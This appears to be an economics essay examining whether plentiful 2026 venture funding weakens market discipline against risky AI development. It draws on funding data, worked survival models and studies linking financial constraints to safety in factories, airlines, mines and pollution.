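# Abundant Investment Capital and Market Selection Against Risky AI Practices

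## The claim, and how AI companies are funded

Market selection is the process by which some firms grow, survive and attract imitators while others shrink or close. In principle it disciplines dangerous conduct without any help from a regulator. A company whose product hurts people loses customers, pays damages and has a harder time with investors, and its rivals take note. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that plentiful investment money weakens this discipline. It concerns risky practices, meaning ways of building, testing or releasing AI that raise the chance of harm to users or other people, and it rests on four premises:

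1. When money is tight, risky practices cost a firm enough to shrink it or close it.
2. Abundant money lets more firms with such practices start, and keeps them alive longer.
3. Abundant money dulls the signals from customers and investors that would otherwise make a firm change course.
4. Abundant money rewards speed over caution.

The claim holds only if firms short of cash are less able to get away with risky practices than rich firms are. Otherwise, there is no discipline for abundant capital to weaken. On a rival account, a shortage of money makes firms take more risks, because a firm close to bankruptcy cuts its testing first and only a rich firm can afford to hold a product back for three months.

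Selection pressure is how much a practice changes a firm's chance of surviving and growing. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 careful and 100 careless AI firms start when investment is scarce, and that 50 of the careful and 30 of the careless survive. Carelessness then lowers a firm's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Now suppose investment becomes plentiful, 200 firms of each kind start, and 80% of the careful and 78% of the careless survive. The difference falls to two points, and careless firms rise from 38% of survivors to 49%. Their number rises from 30 to 156, partly because more firms started. A boom could therefore multiply dangerous firms even if it left the selection pressure on each of them unchanged. If investors also reward speed, careless firms can become more likely to survive than careful ones.

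### Risky practice and business risk

People in finance mostly use "risk" to mean business risk, the chance that a venture loses its investors' money, whether or not it harms anyone else. A venture can have high business risk without engaging in risky practices, and vice versa. For example, a start-up might build a tool for translating old patents and test it for a year. A bad translation would do little harm, but the investors would lose everything if a large competitor gave the same feature away for free. A profitable company with millions of subscribers, on the other hand, might release a companion chatbot to teenagers without checking how it responds to talk of suicide. That would endanger users even though the investors' money may be quite safe.

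Investors have good reason to examine business risk closely, but they have a reason to examine risky practices only where the harm also hurts the company through lost sales, lawsuits or regulation. Evidence that investors accept more business risk in a boom therefore does not by itself show that they accept more danger to the public.

### How venture capital works

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in exchange for shares, usually in successive rounds. A company might raise a few million dollars to build a first product, more to find customers, and much more to expand. Each round sets a valuation, the price that the new shares imply for the whole company. An investor who pays $20 million for a fifth of a company has valued it at $100 million. Newspapers can report that figure even though nobody has paid $100 million, and a private company has no daily share price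 to correct it.

Between funding rounds, a young company usually spends more than it earns. Its runway is how long its cash will last at its current rate of loss. A company with $60 million in the bank that loses $5 million a month has a runway of 12 months. If an accident then drives away customers worth $1 million a month, the runway drops to 10 months, and the managers have to explain the accident to new investors almost at once. If the company had raised another $120 million beforehand, the same accident would have cut its runway from 36 months to 30, and the managers could have put off that explanation for two years or more.

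Investors hope to get their money back through an exit, selling their shares when the company lists on a stock exchange or when another company buys it. Most investments never lead to a large exit. For example, a fund might invest $5 million in each of 20 companies, of which twelve fail completely, seven return $10 million each, and one returns $250 million. The fund would turn $100 million into $320 million, with more than three quarters of the proceeds coming from one company. If that company had failed too, the fund would have lost $30 million. Investors call this pattern the power law. PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data firm and the US venture industry's trade association, described a handful of huge exits in 2026 as the power law's greatest example. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* forecast a few winners and many losers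 in the crowded parts of the AI market.

Such arithmetic makes a 5% chance of a hundredfold return more attractive than a certain doubling, because it returns five times the stake on average instead of twice. Safety isn't directly part of this calculation. But where a company must be early to become the one big winner, a delay for testing lowers the chance of the only outcome the fund really needs, while the accident it prevents may mostly have harmed other people.

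Limited liability is part of the reason. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and the company can pay damages only until its assets run out. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can save $50 million by skipping safety tests, but skipping them creates a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $10 billion. The expected harm to others is $100 million, but the expected loss to the owners is only $10 million, so they gain by skipping the tests. The other $90 million is an externality, a cost that a firm imposes on others and does not pay.

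The same calculation can also count against the claim, because a company with more capital can have more to lose. A company worth $20 billion could pay for the whole accident. If courts would make it pay, its owners face the full $100 million and are better off running the tests.

### Three senses of abundance

"Abundant capital" can mean a large amount of money, a low price of money, or an expectation that more money will follow. The amount is the easiest to count. The price is the interest rate on a loan, or the share of ownership a company gives up for each dollar it raises by selling shares. Interest rates also affect share sales, because a start-up's profits lie far in the future and higher rates reduce what they are worth today. A billion dollars due in ten years is worth about $905 million today at 1% interest, and about $676 million at 4%.

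A company's expectation of future funding is harder to observe and may matter most for its conduct. A company with six months of cash can behave like a rich one if it is confident of raising its next round, while one with three years of cash may start saving at once if it sees no prospect of more. In the extreme case, managers expect someone to cover whatever they lose, which economists call a soft budget constraint.

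In 2026, investors put a record sum into the AI industry while the cost of capital rose and most AI companies could not raise any money.

### The amount of money in 2026

Firms that count venture deals report different totals for the first nine months of 2026. The research company CB Insights counted $698.3 billion worldwide, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Figures from the start-up database Crunchbase add up to roughly $669 billion, with $510 billion for the first half in Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) and $159 billion for the third quarter in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG's figures add up to the highest total, about $731 billion. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) put the first two quarters at $332.9 billion and $227.4 billion,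 and KPMG (2026) put the third at $170.9 billion.

The data providers disagree partly over which investments to count. CB Insights includes a $2.2 billion investment in Liverpool Football Club among Europe's largest rounds of the third quarter. It also ranks OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first worldwide for that quarter with $10 billion, whereas the largest rounds on Crunchbase's list are two of $5 billion. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern, but combining figures from different providers would produce false trends. CB Insights' series has the advantage of showing AI and the largest recipients separately.

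By that count, AI companies raised $495.5 billion in the nine months, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier and 71% of all venture investment. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $95 billion, together about a third of the world's venture investment in that period. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) reports total venture investment of $469 billion for all of 2025, with 48% going to AI companies.

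The boom extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. All other start-ups worldwide raised about $471 billion in nine months, slightly more than all start-ups, including those two, raised in 2025. Companies outside AI raised about $203 billion in the same nine months, compared with about $244 billion in all of 2025, a modestly faster pace.

The same pattern is stronger in the United States. NVCA (2026) reported $515.8 billion of US venture investment through September, about 44% above the previous full-year record, set in 2021. AI companies accounted for 82.7% of it, or around $427 billion, which is more than all US start-ups raised in the whole of 2021. Some of the increase in any such share is probably relabelling, since the influx of money also affects how widely companies apply the AI label, as International Business Times points out.

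Very large rounds drive these totals. In the first quarter, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion, Elon Musk's xAI $20 billion and the self-driving car company Waymo $16 billion, according to AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026), citing KPMG. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026) reported that OpenAI's round alone exceeded every earlier quarterly total in the PitchBook-NVCA data. The largest rounds in the third quarter were much smaller. OpenAI raised $10 billion, the data company Databricks and the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence $5 billion each, and Crusoe, which builds data centers, $3.9 billion.

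Capital is much less abundant outside the largest deals. CB Insights counted 299 rounds of $100 million or more in the third quarter, about 4% of all deals, and they took around 80% of the money. The median round in the first nine months was $3.4 million, up from $3 million in 2025. The number of deals fell by 18.1% from a year earlier, to almost 23,500, and AI deals fell by 21.4%. Capital is also concentrated among venture funds, which raise money from pension funds and other investors before they invest it. NVCA found that funds of $500 million or more were 6% of those closed in the United States and collected 78.1% of the capital. Only 81 first-time funds closed in the first nine months, a pace that would give 2026 the fewest in a decade.

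Falling deal counts are some evidence against the premise that abundant money leads to more new firms, but they do not refute it, because they include later rounds as well as first ones. PitchBook estimated that first-time financings in the United States were running at about 5,500 a year in 2025, close to the 2021 high of 5,722. Crunchbase found that half of all the capital invested in the third quarter of 2026 went to companies founded since 2022. New AI companies are clearly getting money, some of them enormous amounts, but it is less clear whether there are unusually many of them in 2026.

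### Signs of tightening

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made borrowing more expensive in September 2026 by raising its benchmark interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point (CBS News, *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*). It held the rate at 3.75% to 4% in October, when traders were betting on another rise in December (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*).

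AI is one of the causes of higher borrowing costs. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that yields on two- to ten-year US government bonds rose by around 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings. One explanation offered was competition for capital from companies borrowing heavily to build AI infrastructure. Lenders were also charging the largest data-center owners rates well above the government's. In *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, Roytburg (2026) quotes the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, as saying that "the competition for capital is real." Smaller builders seem to find it much harder to raise money. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) cites a report by the newsletter Newcomer that bonds of the data-center company CoreWeave yielded 15%,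 and that a competitor, Firmus, had withdrawn its share listing.

So capital in 2026 is abundant but no longer cheap. It also isn't clear that the boom is a bubble, meaning a rise in asset prices beyond what the assets' expected earnings justify. According to the same Fed minutes, actual and expected earnings account for all of the year's rise in US share prices, and prices had fallen relative to earnings. But this evidence covers listed companies, and most AI start-ups are not listed.

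Expectations of further funding are the most uneven of all. NVCA counted 992 active US unicorns (private companies valued at $1 billion or more) with a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion, and only 18 stock-market listings in the third quarter. PitchBook and NVCA found that, at the end of 2025, 41% of unicorns had not raised money since at least 2022. Some may earn enough not to need it, but others are presumably spending cash they raised earlier, at valuations no investor would now accept.

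Even OpenAI has met some resistance. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the moment "ill-advised" for a listing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that markets were not the reason for the delay, and *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) connected it with worries about safety. By December, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investor demand fell short of its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. The amount sought fell by a third, but the price changed only slightly: raising $20 billion would require selling about 1.6% of the company at the new valuation, compared with 1.4% at the old one.

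## When markets punish risky practices

The idea that competition can eliminate bad practices without anybody intending it goes back to Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that managers cannot really maximise profit, because they do not know what their decisions will bring. They guess, copy and try things, and the firms that make losses close while the rest carry on. In one of his illustrations, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on that road get far and may look well informed, although they were only lucky. If every road had petrol stations, the choice of road would no longer matter. Similarly, if capital is plentiful, AI companies' choices about safety might no longer affect which companies survive.

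Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built formal models of the process in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The firms in these models follow routines, which are settled ways of doing things such as setting a price or testing a product. Firms differ in their routines (variation), those with profitable routines grow while others shrink or close (differing survival), and struggling firms look for something better, often by copying a successful rival (imitation). So the practice of testing for three months before each release will spread through an industry if it is profitable. Preventing harm adds to that profit only to the extent that the firm would have had to pay for the harm.

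Market selection also works badly against practices that rarely cause accidents. Suppose careless firms save $2 million a year and have a 1% yearly chance of a ruinous accident. After three years, about 97 in every 100 are still running, each $6 million richer than a careful rival, and a firm looking for another to imitate will probably choose one of them. A kind of disaster that has never happened creates selection pressure only through people who anticipate it.

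### A worked example

Consider two firms over three years. The careful firm spends $10 million a year. The careless firm spends $8 million, but each year it has a 20% chance of an accident that costs it $30 million. To keep things simple, the careful firm has no accidents and neither firm has any sales, so both pay their costs from the cash they start with.

If each firm starts with $40 million, the careful firm finishes with $10 million. The careless firm would finish with $16 million if nothing went wrong, but a single accident in any year would ruin it. It survives only if it avoids an accident three years in a row, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. Carelessness therefore lowers its chance of survival by 49 percentage points. If each firm starts with $200 million, the careless firm could pay for an accident every year and still have $86 million, so both survive and the selection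 pressure disappears.

Now suppose that the firm bears only $3 million of the $30 million cost of an accident, other people bear the rest, and both firms start with $28 million. The careful firm needs $30 million and runs out of money in the third year. The careless firm needs $24 million, which leaves enough for one accident but not two. Its probability of survival is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 90%. Selection now favours carelessness, and giving both firms $200 million would remove that pressure too.

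| Starting cash | Firm's cost per accident | Careful firm survives | Careless firm survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28 million | $30 million | 0% | 51% |
| $28 million | $3 million | 0% | 90% |
| $40 million | $30 million | 100% | 51% |
| $40 million | $3 million | 100% | 100% |
| $200 million | $30 million | 100% | 100% |
| $200 million | $3 million | 100% | 100% |

With $28 million, the careless firm has the better chance even if it pays for the whole accident, because its rival cannot afford to be careful for three years. The rival account describes this situation, in which poor firms cut safety first. The claim about abundant capital requires a situation like the one in the third row, where firms can pay for caution but not for an accident.

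Market selection depends on how fast firms grow as well as whether they survive. A careless firm that pays for all the harm it causes spends 8 + 0.2 × 30 = $14 million a year on average, against $10 million for the careful one. At those rates $200 million lasts about 14 years instead of 20, so a rich careless firm still falls behind, but much later. A careless firm that pays only $3 million per accident spends $8.6 million a year on average and pulls ahead. Carelessness is cheaper whenever the firm pays less than $10 million per accident, which is a third of the harm.

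### How harm comes back to a firm

The $27 million that falls on others in the second case is an externality. Customers, courts, regulators, insurers and staff can each make the firm bear some of it.

Customers can leave a company if they hear about the harm it causes and care about it, but the victims are often other people. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, for instance, the people they cheat are not the advertisers who pay Facebook. Customers may also punish the wrong company. According to De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, people who see one AI system fail tend to lose trust in others as well. Market selection depends on careless companies losing more customers than careful ones, so it weakens when careful companies also lose customers over a careless rival's accident. De Freitas also found that people blame companies more when they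 overstate what their AI can do, which restores some of the difference between companies.

A lawsuit requires a victim who knows what caused the harm and can prove it. Some lawsuits succeed, and Meta closed Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. But the company must also be able to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analyses firms that can't pay in full, so that damages are limited to what they own. In the example above, care costs an extra $2 million a year and prevents a 20% chance of an accident, so it saves money only for a firm with more than $10 million to lose. A poorer firm saves money by being careless, even if it is legally liable for all the harm.

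More capital therefore helps, but only if the company still has the money when the accident happens. A company that raises $200 million and spends $195 million of it on computing has little more to lose than a poor one.

Regulators can act where no individual could sue, but they have to detect the violation first, and the law limits their fines. Insurers can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them, if they can tell which firms are careless. Staff who know of a danger can object, resign or warn the public, but many own shares in the company and would lose money by speaking up.

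Companies' reports give a rough idea of which AI harms matter to investors. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would think important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether the company had named that kind of risk before the incident or in its next report. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

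Two incidents at Google in November 2024 illustrate the gap. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not warn investors of that type of risk before or afterwards. The pattern holds within companies as well as between them. Alphabet had warned in advance of the risk behind 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

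These figures measure disclosure. An undisclosed harm may still have cost the company something, and disclosure doesn't prove that a harm was expensive. The share of incidents involving a kind of risk that the company never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. AI accidents may have started to cost companies more, or lawyers may simply have added AI to their standard lists. The second explanation fits the fact that companies rarely rewrote a warning to reflect a recent incident. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

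### How share prices react

Event studies measure investors' reactions more directly. The researcher estimates a share's return around the date of an event from how the rest of the market moved, and attributes the difference between the actual and estimated returns, called the abnormal return, to the news.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' market value, with larger losses for small firms and for more recent failures. Inaccurate output had the largest effect, followed by problems with safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. The order makes sense if investors think mainly about paying customers, who notice a wrong answer sooner than an unfair one. The result for small firms also fits the worked example, since the loss from the same accident is a larger share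 of a small firm's value.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss, 21%. But it covers only five US firms, so a single collapse could account for most of the average. Share prices in the rest of the financial industry fell by 0.13% over three days, so careful competitors also lost a little value.

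Fines seem to matter less. In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) examined 31 fines, worth €1.83 billion, that European authorities imposed on listed companies between 2020 and 2022. The fall in the share price was statistically significant in only three cases, and larger fines did not bring significantly larger falls. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues conclude that some companies see a fine as a price they are willing to pay repeatedly.

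That conclusion is probably too strong. The fines were for breaches of data protection law, and not all of them had much to do with AI. Investors may also have reacted months earlier, when the misconduct first became known. The test could easily have missed real losses, since shares in Ticketmaster's parent fell 20% more than expected and Twitter's 18%, yet neither result was statistically significant. The significant results are also hard to interpret. Amazon, which was worth more than a trillion dollars, had an abnormal loss of 13%. That is over a hundred times its €746 million fine, so other news must have caused most of the loss.

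The largest study, *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026), covers corporate misconduct in general. It used 44,859 news items about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) failings and found losses of up to about $90 million. Investors reacted more strongly when the matter was financially important to the firm. A $90 million loss is less than 0.1% of the value of a $100 billion company.

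Investors can also react before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied US companies outside the technology sector after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over roughly two weeks, the fifth of companies with the worst ESG ratings had abnormal returns of about −2.9%, and the fifth with the best ratings about +1.0%. The difference was larger among companies with more exposure to AI and was most strongly linked to ratings for data privacy and security. Options that pay out in a crash became more expensive for companies with poor social ratings, while analysts' revisions to profit forecasts did not differ between badly rated and well-rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors wanted a higher return for owning shares in companies more likely to have an AI accident.

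If they are right, carelessness raises a company's cost of capital even without an accident, a pressure that abundant money might relieve. But they also found that, among companies with high exposure to AI, buying those with the worst ratings and betting against those with the best returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. A premium that large should have pushed prices down by far more than 4% in the first place, so some of the return must have another source.

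Share prices seem to react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk, according to a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. All of this evidence concerns listed companies. Investors in a private start-up may not respond to an accident until the next funding round.

### Safety spending along the supply chain

Many companies that use AI build on a model they buy from another firm, so a flaw in one firm's model can cause another firm's accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models this with one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then pay for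 more safety training before they all compete for customers. Only the agencies bear the cost when something goes wrong.

An agency's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/*n*^β. Here *n* is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, *b* is how expensive accidents are, β is how quickly more data reduces them, and *a* covers everything else. The agency adds data until a further example costs more than it saves. If the provider has not already supplied more than that, this happens at

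*n* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of data and *A* is how much profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises.

Competition increases safety spending because an agency with higher costs loses customers to its rivals. The agency counts this as a loss, but much of it is a gain for the rivals, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas give each agency about 53% more safety data than the industry's optimum.

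But more competitors can also reduce safety. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five cuts each agency's safety data by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from lowering its unit cost. With many more agencies, the total can rise again, because the provider can charge all of them for a safer model.

The provider's incentive is weaker. A safer model is worth more to every agency, but the provider keeps only the share of that value it negotiates. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it keeps half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that it may buy less than half the amount of safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the shortfall, at greater expense, as long as they still pay for some safety training themselves.

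All this depends on the agencies paying for accidents. If they bear a tenth of the harm, as in the second case of the worked example, and *b* falls to a tenth of its value, then with β at 1 the safety data falls to about a third of its previous amount. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic accidents and assumes that no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out, which excludes the winner-takes-all contests that race models describe. No firm in the model goes bankrupt, so the model covers what firms choose to spend but not selection among them.

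### Liability, insurance and reporting rules

Legislators can change how much of the harm a firm bears. In Tsoy's model, when β is 1, quadrupling the cost of an accident to the firm doubles its safety data. But US law largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post, which may help explain why Allmendinger and colleagues found no disclosure of the relevant risk for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation.

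The maximum fines are high for companies with large sales. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. Britain's Online Safety Act allows up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. Both ceilings depend on sales, not on how much money a company has raised. A company that has raised €5 billion from investors and has €100 million in annual sales could be fined at most €35 million under the AI Act for a prohibited practice, or 0.7% of what it raised.

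Contracts can also shift liability. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that some AI suppliers have promised to cover their customers' losses without limit to keep up sales. This gives the supplier a direct reason to prevent accidents, as long as it has the money to keep its promise. If it doesn't, Shavell's problem returns. One remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance.

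Insurance can make selection much stronger. Suppose an insurer can tell the two firms in the worked example apart and charges each its expected losses. The careful firm pays nothing, and the careless one pays $6 million a year, which brings its yearly costs to $14 million. The careless firm starts with $40 million, so it is certain to run out of money in the third year, whereas without insurance it had a 51% chance of surviving. If the insurer cannot tell the firms apart and charges both $3 million a year, both survive, and insurance has removed the selection pressure.

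Tomei and colleagues point to owners of commercial buildings, who put on new roofs and made other improvements when their premiums rose. AI is harder to insure because insurers cannot easily inspect how a model reaches its answers and the law on who pays is unsettled. Thousands of products may also rely on the same model, so one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once.

Customers, insurers and investors can only react to accidents they know about. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also requires developers to report incidents to the authorities. According to TIME, only the most serious incidents qualify under either law. These reports can lead to an investigation or a fine, but customers choosing between chatbots will not see them. Public reporting can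 improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in US mines fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in their financial reports.

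## What firms short of money do about safety

In the worked example, a firm that started with $28 million could not afford to stay careful for three years. If this is typical of firms short of money, tight funding closes some firms and makes others careless, and plentiful funding could make AI safer. Most economists who have looked for a link between tight funding and carelessness in factories, airlines and mines have found one.

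### Debt, cash and injuries at work

A firm faces a financing constraint when it cannot raise money for spending it would otherwise undertake. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether such constraints lead to more injuries. They matched a US government survey of injuries with company accounts for 2002 to 2009, which gave them 43,721 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms.

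Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries that made the worker miss at least a day of work rose by 6.5%. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so the result isn't simply due to dangerous industries borrowing more. Higher injury rates did not predict higher debt later, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

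The results for cash are weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but that relation disappeared when each workplace was compared with itself over time. This matters for start-ups, which often have little debt and depend on cash to keep operating.

Cohn and Wardlaw then studied three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In late 2007 credit markets froze, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due soon afterwards. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which enriched oil producers that also owned workplaces in other industries. In all three cases, injury rates fell when firms gained money and rose when they lost it, relative to similar workplaces that the event had not affected.

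The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The actual events had much smaller effects. The tax holiday lowered injury rates by about 2.4%, and the credit freeze raised them by about 2.8%. The oil result rests on only 150 workplaces owned by 19 firms, and the credit-freeze result is weaker because injury trends in the two groups already differed before the freeze. But any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three largely unrelated groups of firms.

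### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents in the data are events that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. Rose estimated how an airline's accident rate depended on its operating margin in the previous year (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue), controlling for factors such as flight length and the general improvement in safety over time.

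A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with itself over time, which is evidence against the idea that good management alone explains both higher profits and better safety.

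The relation seems to come mainly from the smaller airlines. For them, Rose's estimates imply 14% to 19% fewer accidents for the same increase in margin, while the largest airlines show no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish that difference firmly. It is clearer in reports of lesser hazards, called incidents, which fell as profits rose at small and medium-sized airlines but increased with profits at large ones. But careful airlines may report more of their incidents, so the increase doesn't prove that large airlines became more dangerous as their profits grew. Rose suggests that regulators may have supervised the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines had less trouble raising money.

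Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, used mishandled baggage and late flights to measure airline quality. These don't measure safety, but they also depend on spending that an airline can cut. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress and was better in bankruptcy than in distress. A US bankruptcy court holds creditors off while a company reorganises, so relief from immediate payments may explain part of the improvement.

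Pressure from lenders also increases workplace injuries. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it is run and can push it to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches.

### Harm to outsiders

Pollution is a closer parallel to many AI harms than workplace or airline accidents are. Workers can ask for higher pay in a dangerous job and passengers can choose another airline, but people who live near a factory have less influence over it. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, used three events that changed US companies' access to money and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when their financial constraints eased. The constraints mattered more where regulators and outside monitors were weak. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access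 to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found a similar result using state laws that made it easier for some companies to borrow.

This is probably the best evidence for the rival account, because most of the victims were neither customers nor staff. It also suggests that a shortage of money could do more damage in AI than in aviation, since outsiders find it harder to check what an AI company has tested.

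### Why safety is easy to postpone

Safety measures cost money now and pay off later, through fewer stoppages, fewer lawsuits and lower wages for less dangerous work. Serious accidents are rare, so a manager can seldom show investors that a new machine or training course prevented one. A firm short of cash may therefore turn down safety spending that would more than pay for itself. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. Investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

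Larger financial reserves seem to give workers some protection. *The differing impacts of operational and financial slack on occupational safety* examined 3,945 listed US firms and found that cutting spare operating resources, such as inventory, harmed workers, but less so in firms with more financial slack.

### Why a poor firm may hurry

A firm that may run out of money also has a reason to finish early. Danmo Lin, in *R&D Investment under Financial Constraints and Competition*, models a firm with one research project and an existing business that brings in cash. At the start, the firm chooses how much to spend on the project each year, *R*. Higher spending can make the discovery more valuable, earlier, or both. An unconstrained firm can always raise more money, but a constrained firm has to pay for the project out of its cash flow, *X*. If *X* falls to *R*, it must abandon the project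 and gets nothing.

For an unconstrained firm, the project is worth

(*uλ* − *R*) / (*λ* + *r*),

where *u* is the expected value of the discovery, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives and *r* is the interest rate. For a constrained firm it is worth

[(*uλ* − *R*) / (*λ* + *j* + *r*)] × [1 − (*X*/*R*)^*α*].

Here *j* is the yearly rate at which a disaster wipes out the existing business, and *α* is a negative number that depends on how the cash flow behaves and how soon the discovery is likely to come. The risk of disaster works like a higher interest rate and makes an early discovery more valuable. The second bracket reflects the danger of running out of money first. Higher spending lowers this bracket by bringing *R* closer to *X*, but also raises it by bringing the discovery forward.

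In Lin's main example, the existing business is shrinking by 20% a year and has a 10% yearly chance of disaster. The constrained firm spends 13.8 a year, about twice the unconstrained firm's 6.8, and can expect its discovery after about four years instead of five. Lin notes that the cash flow could also represent money from a venture capital investor, in which case the disaster would be the investor's withdrawal. If the yearly chance of disaster rises from 10% to 50%, the constrained firm doubles its spending again, to about 28.

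The result holds only if spending can speed up the project. If spending only raises the discovery's value, the constrained firm always spends less than the unconstrained one. A little more money also doesn't necessarily make a constrained firm spend less. In the same example, a larger cash flow leads it to spend more on the project, because it can sustain a high rate of spending for longer.

Lin's model does not include safety, and its firms hurry by spending more. But a firm can also hurry by skipping tests, which saves money as well as time. Suppose a start-up has cash for 12 months and needs 10 months to build a product and 4 to test it. It has to skip at least half the testing to launch before the money runs out. With cash for 24 months, it could finish all the tests and have 10 months left.

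Lin also considers a race between a firm short of money and one that isn't. As the poor firm spends faster, the rich one at first speeds up too, but beyond a certain point it slows down and waits for its rival to run out of money. A rich AI company could use that wait for testing. But this only works against a rival that might run out of money, and abundant capital makes such rivals rarer.

### When more money brings more accidents

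Metal mines, however, provide the clearest evidence that safety can worsen when firms earn more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared accident records from US mines with the world prices of 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. No single mine can influence those prices, so a rise is a windfall for its owner. A 1% higher price led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter and 0.13% more breaches of safety rules. At that rate, a 20% price rise would mean roughly 3% more injuries per worker.

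Charles and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A higher metal price gives the mine more money for safety equipment but also makes every hour of production more valuable, so stopping for training or repairs costs more. To separate the effects, they looked at mines whose parent company also owned a mine producing a different metal. When the other metal's price rose, the parent had more money to share, but stopping the first mine for an hour cost no more than before, and injuries there fell.

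Extra money made mines safer when it came without a boom in their own market, but such a boom made them more dangerous. Inexperienced new workers explain only part of the rise in injuries, because injuries also rose among miners who had been at the same mine for more than six months.

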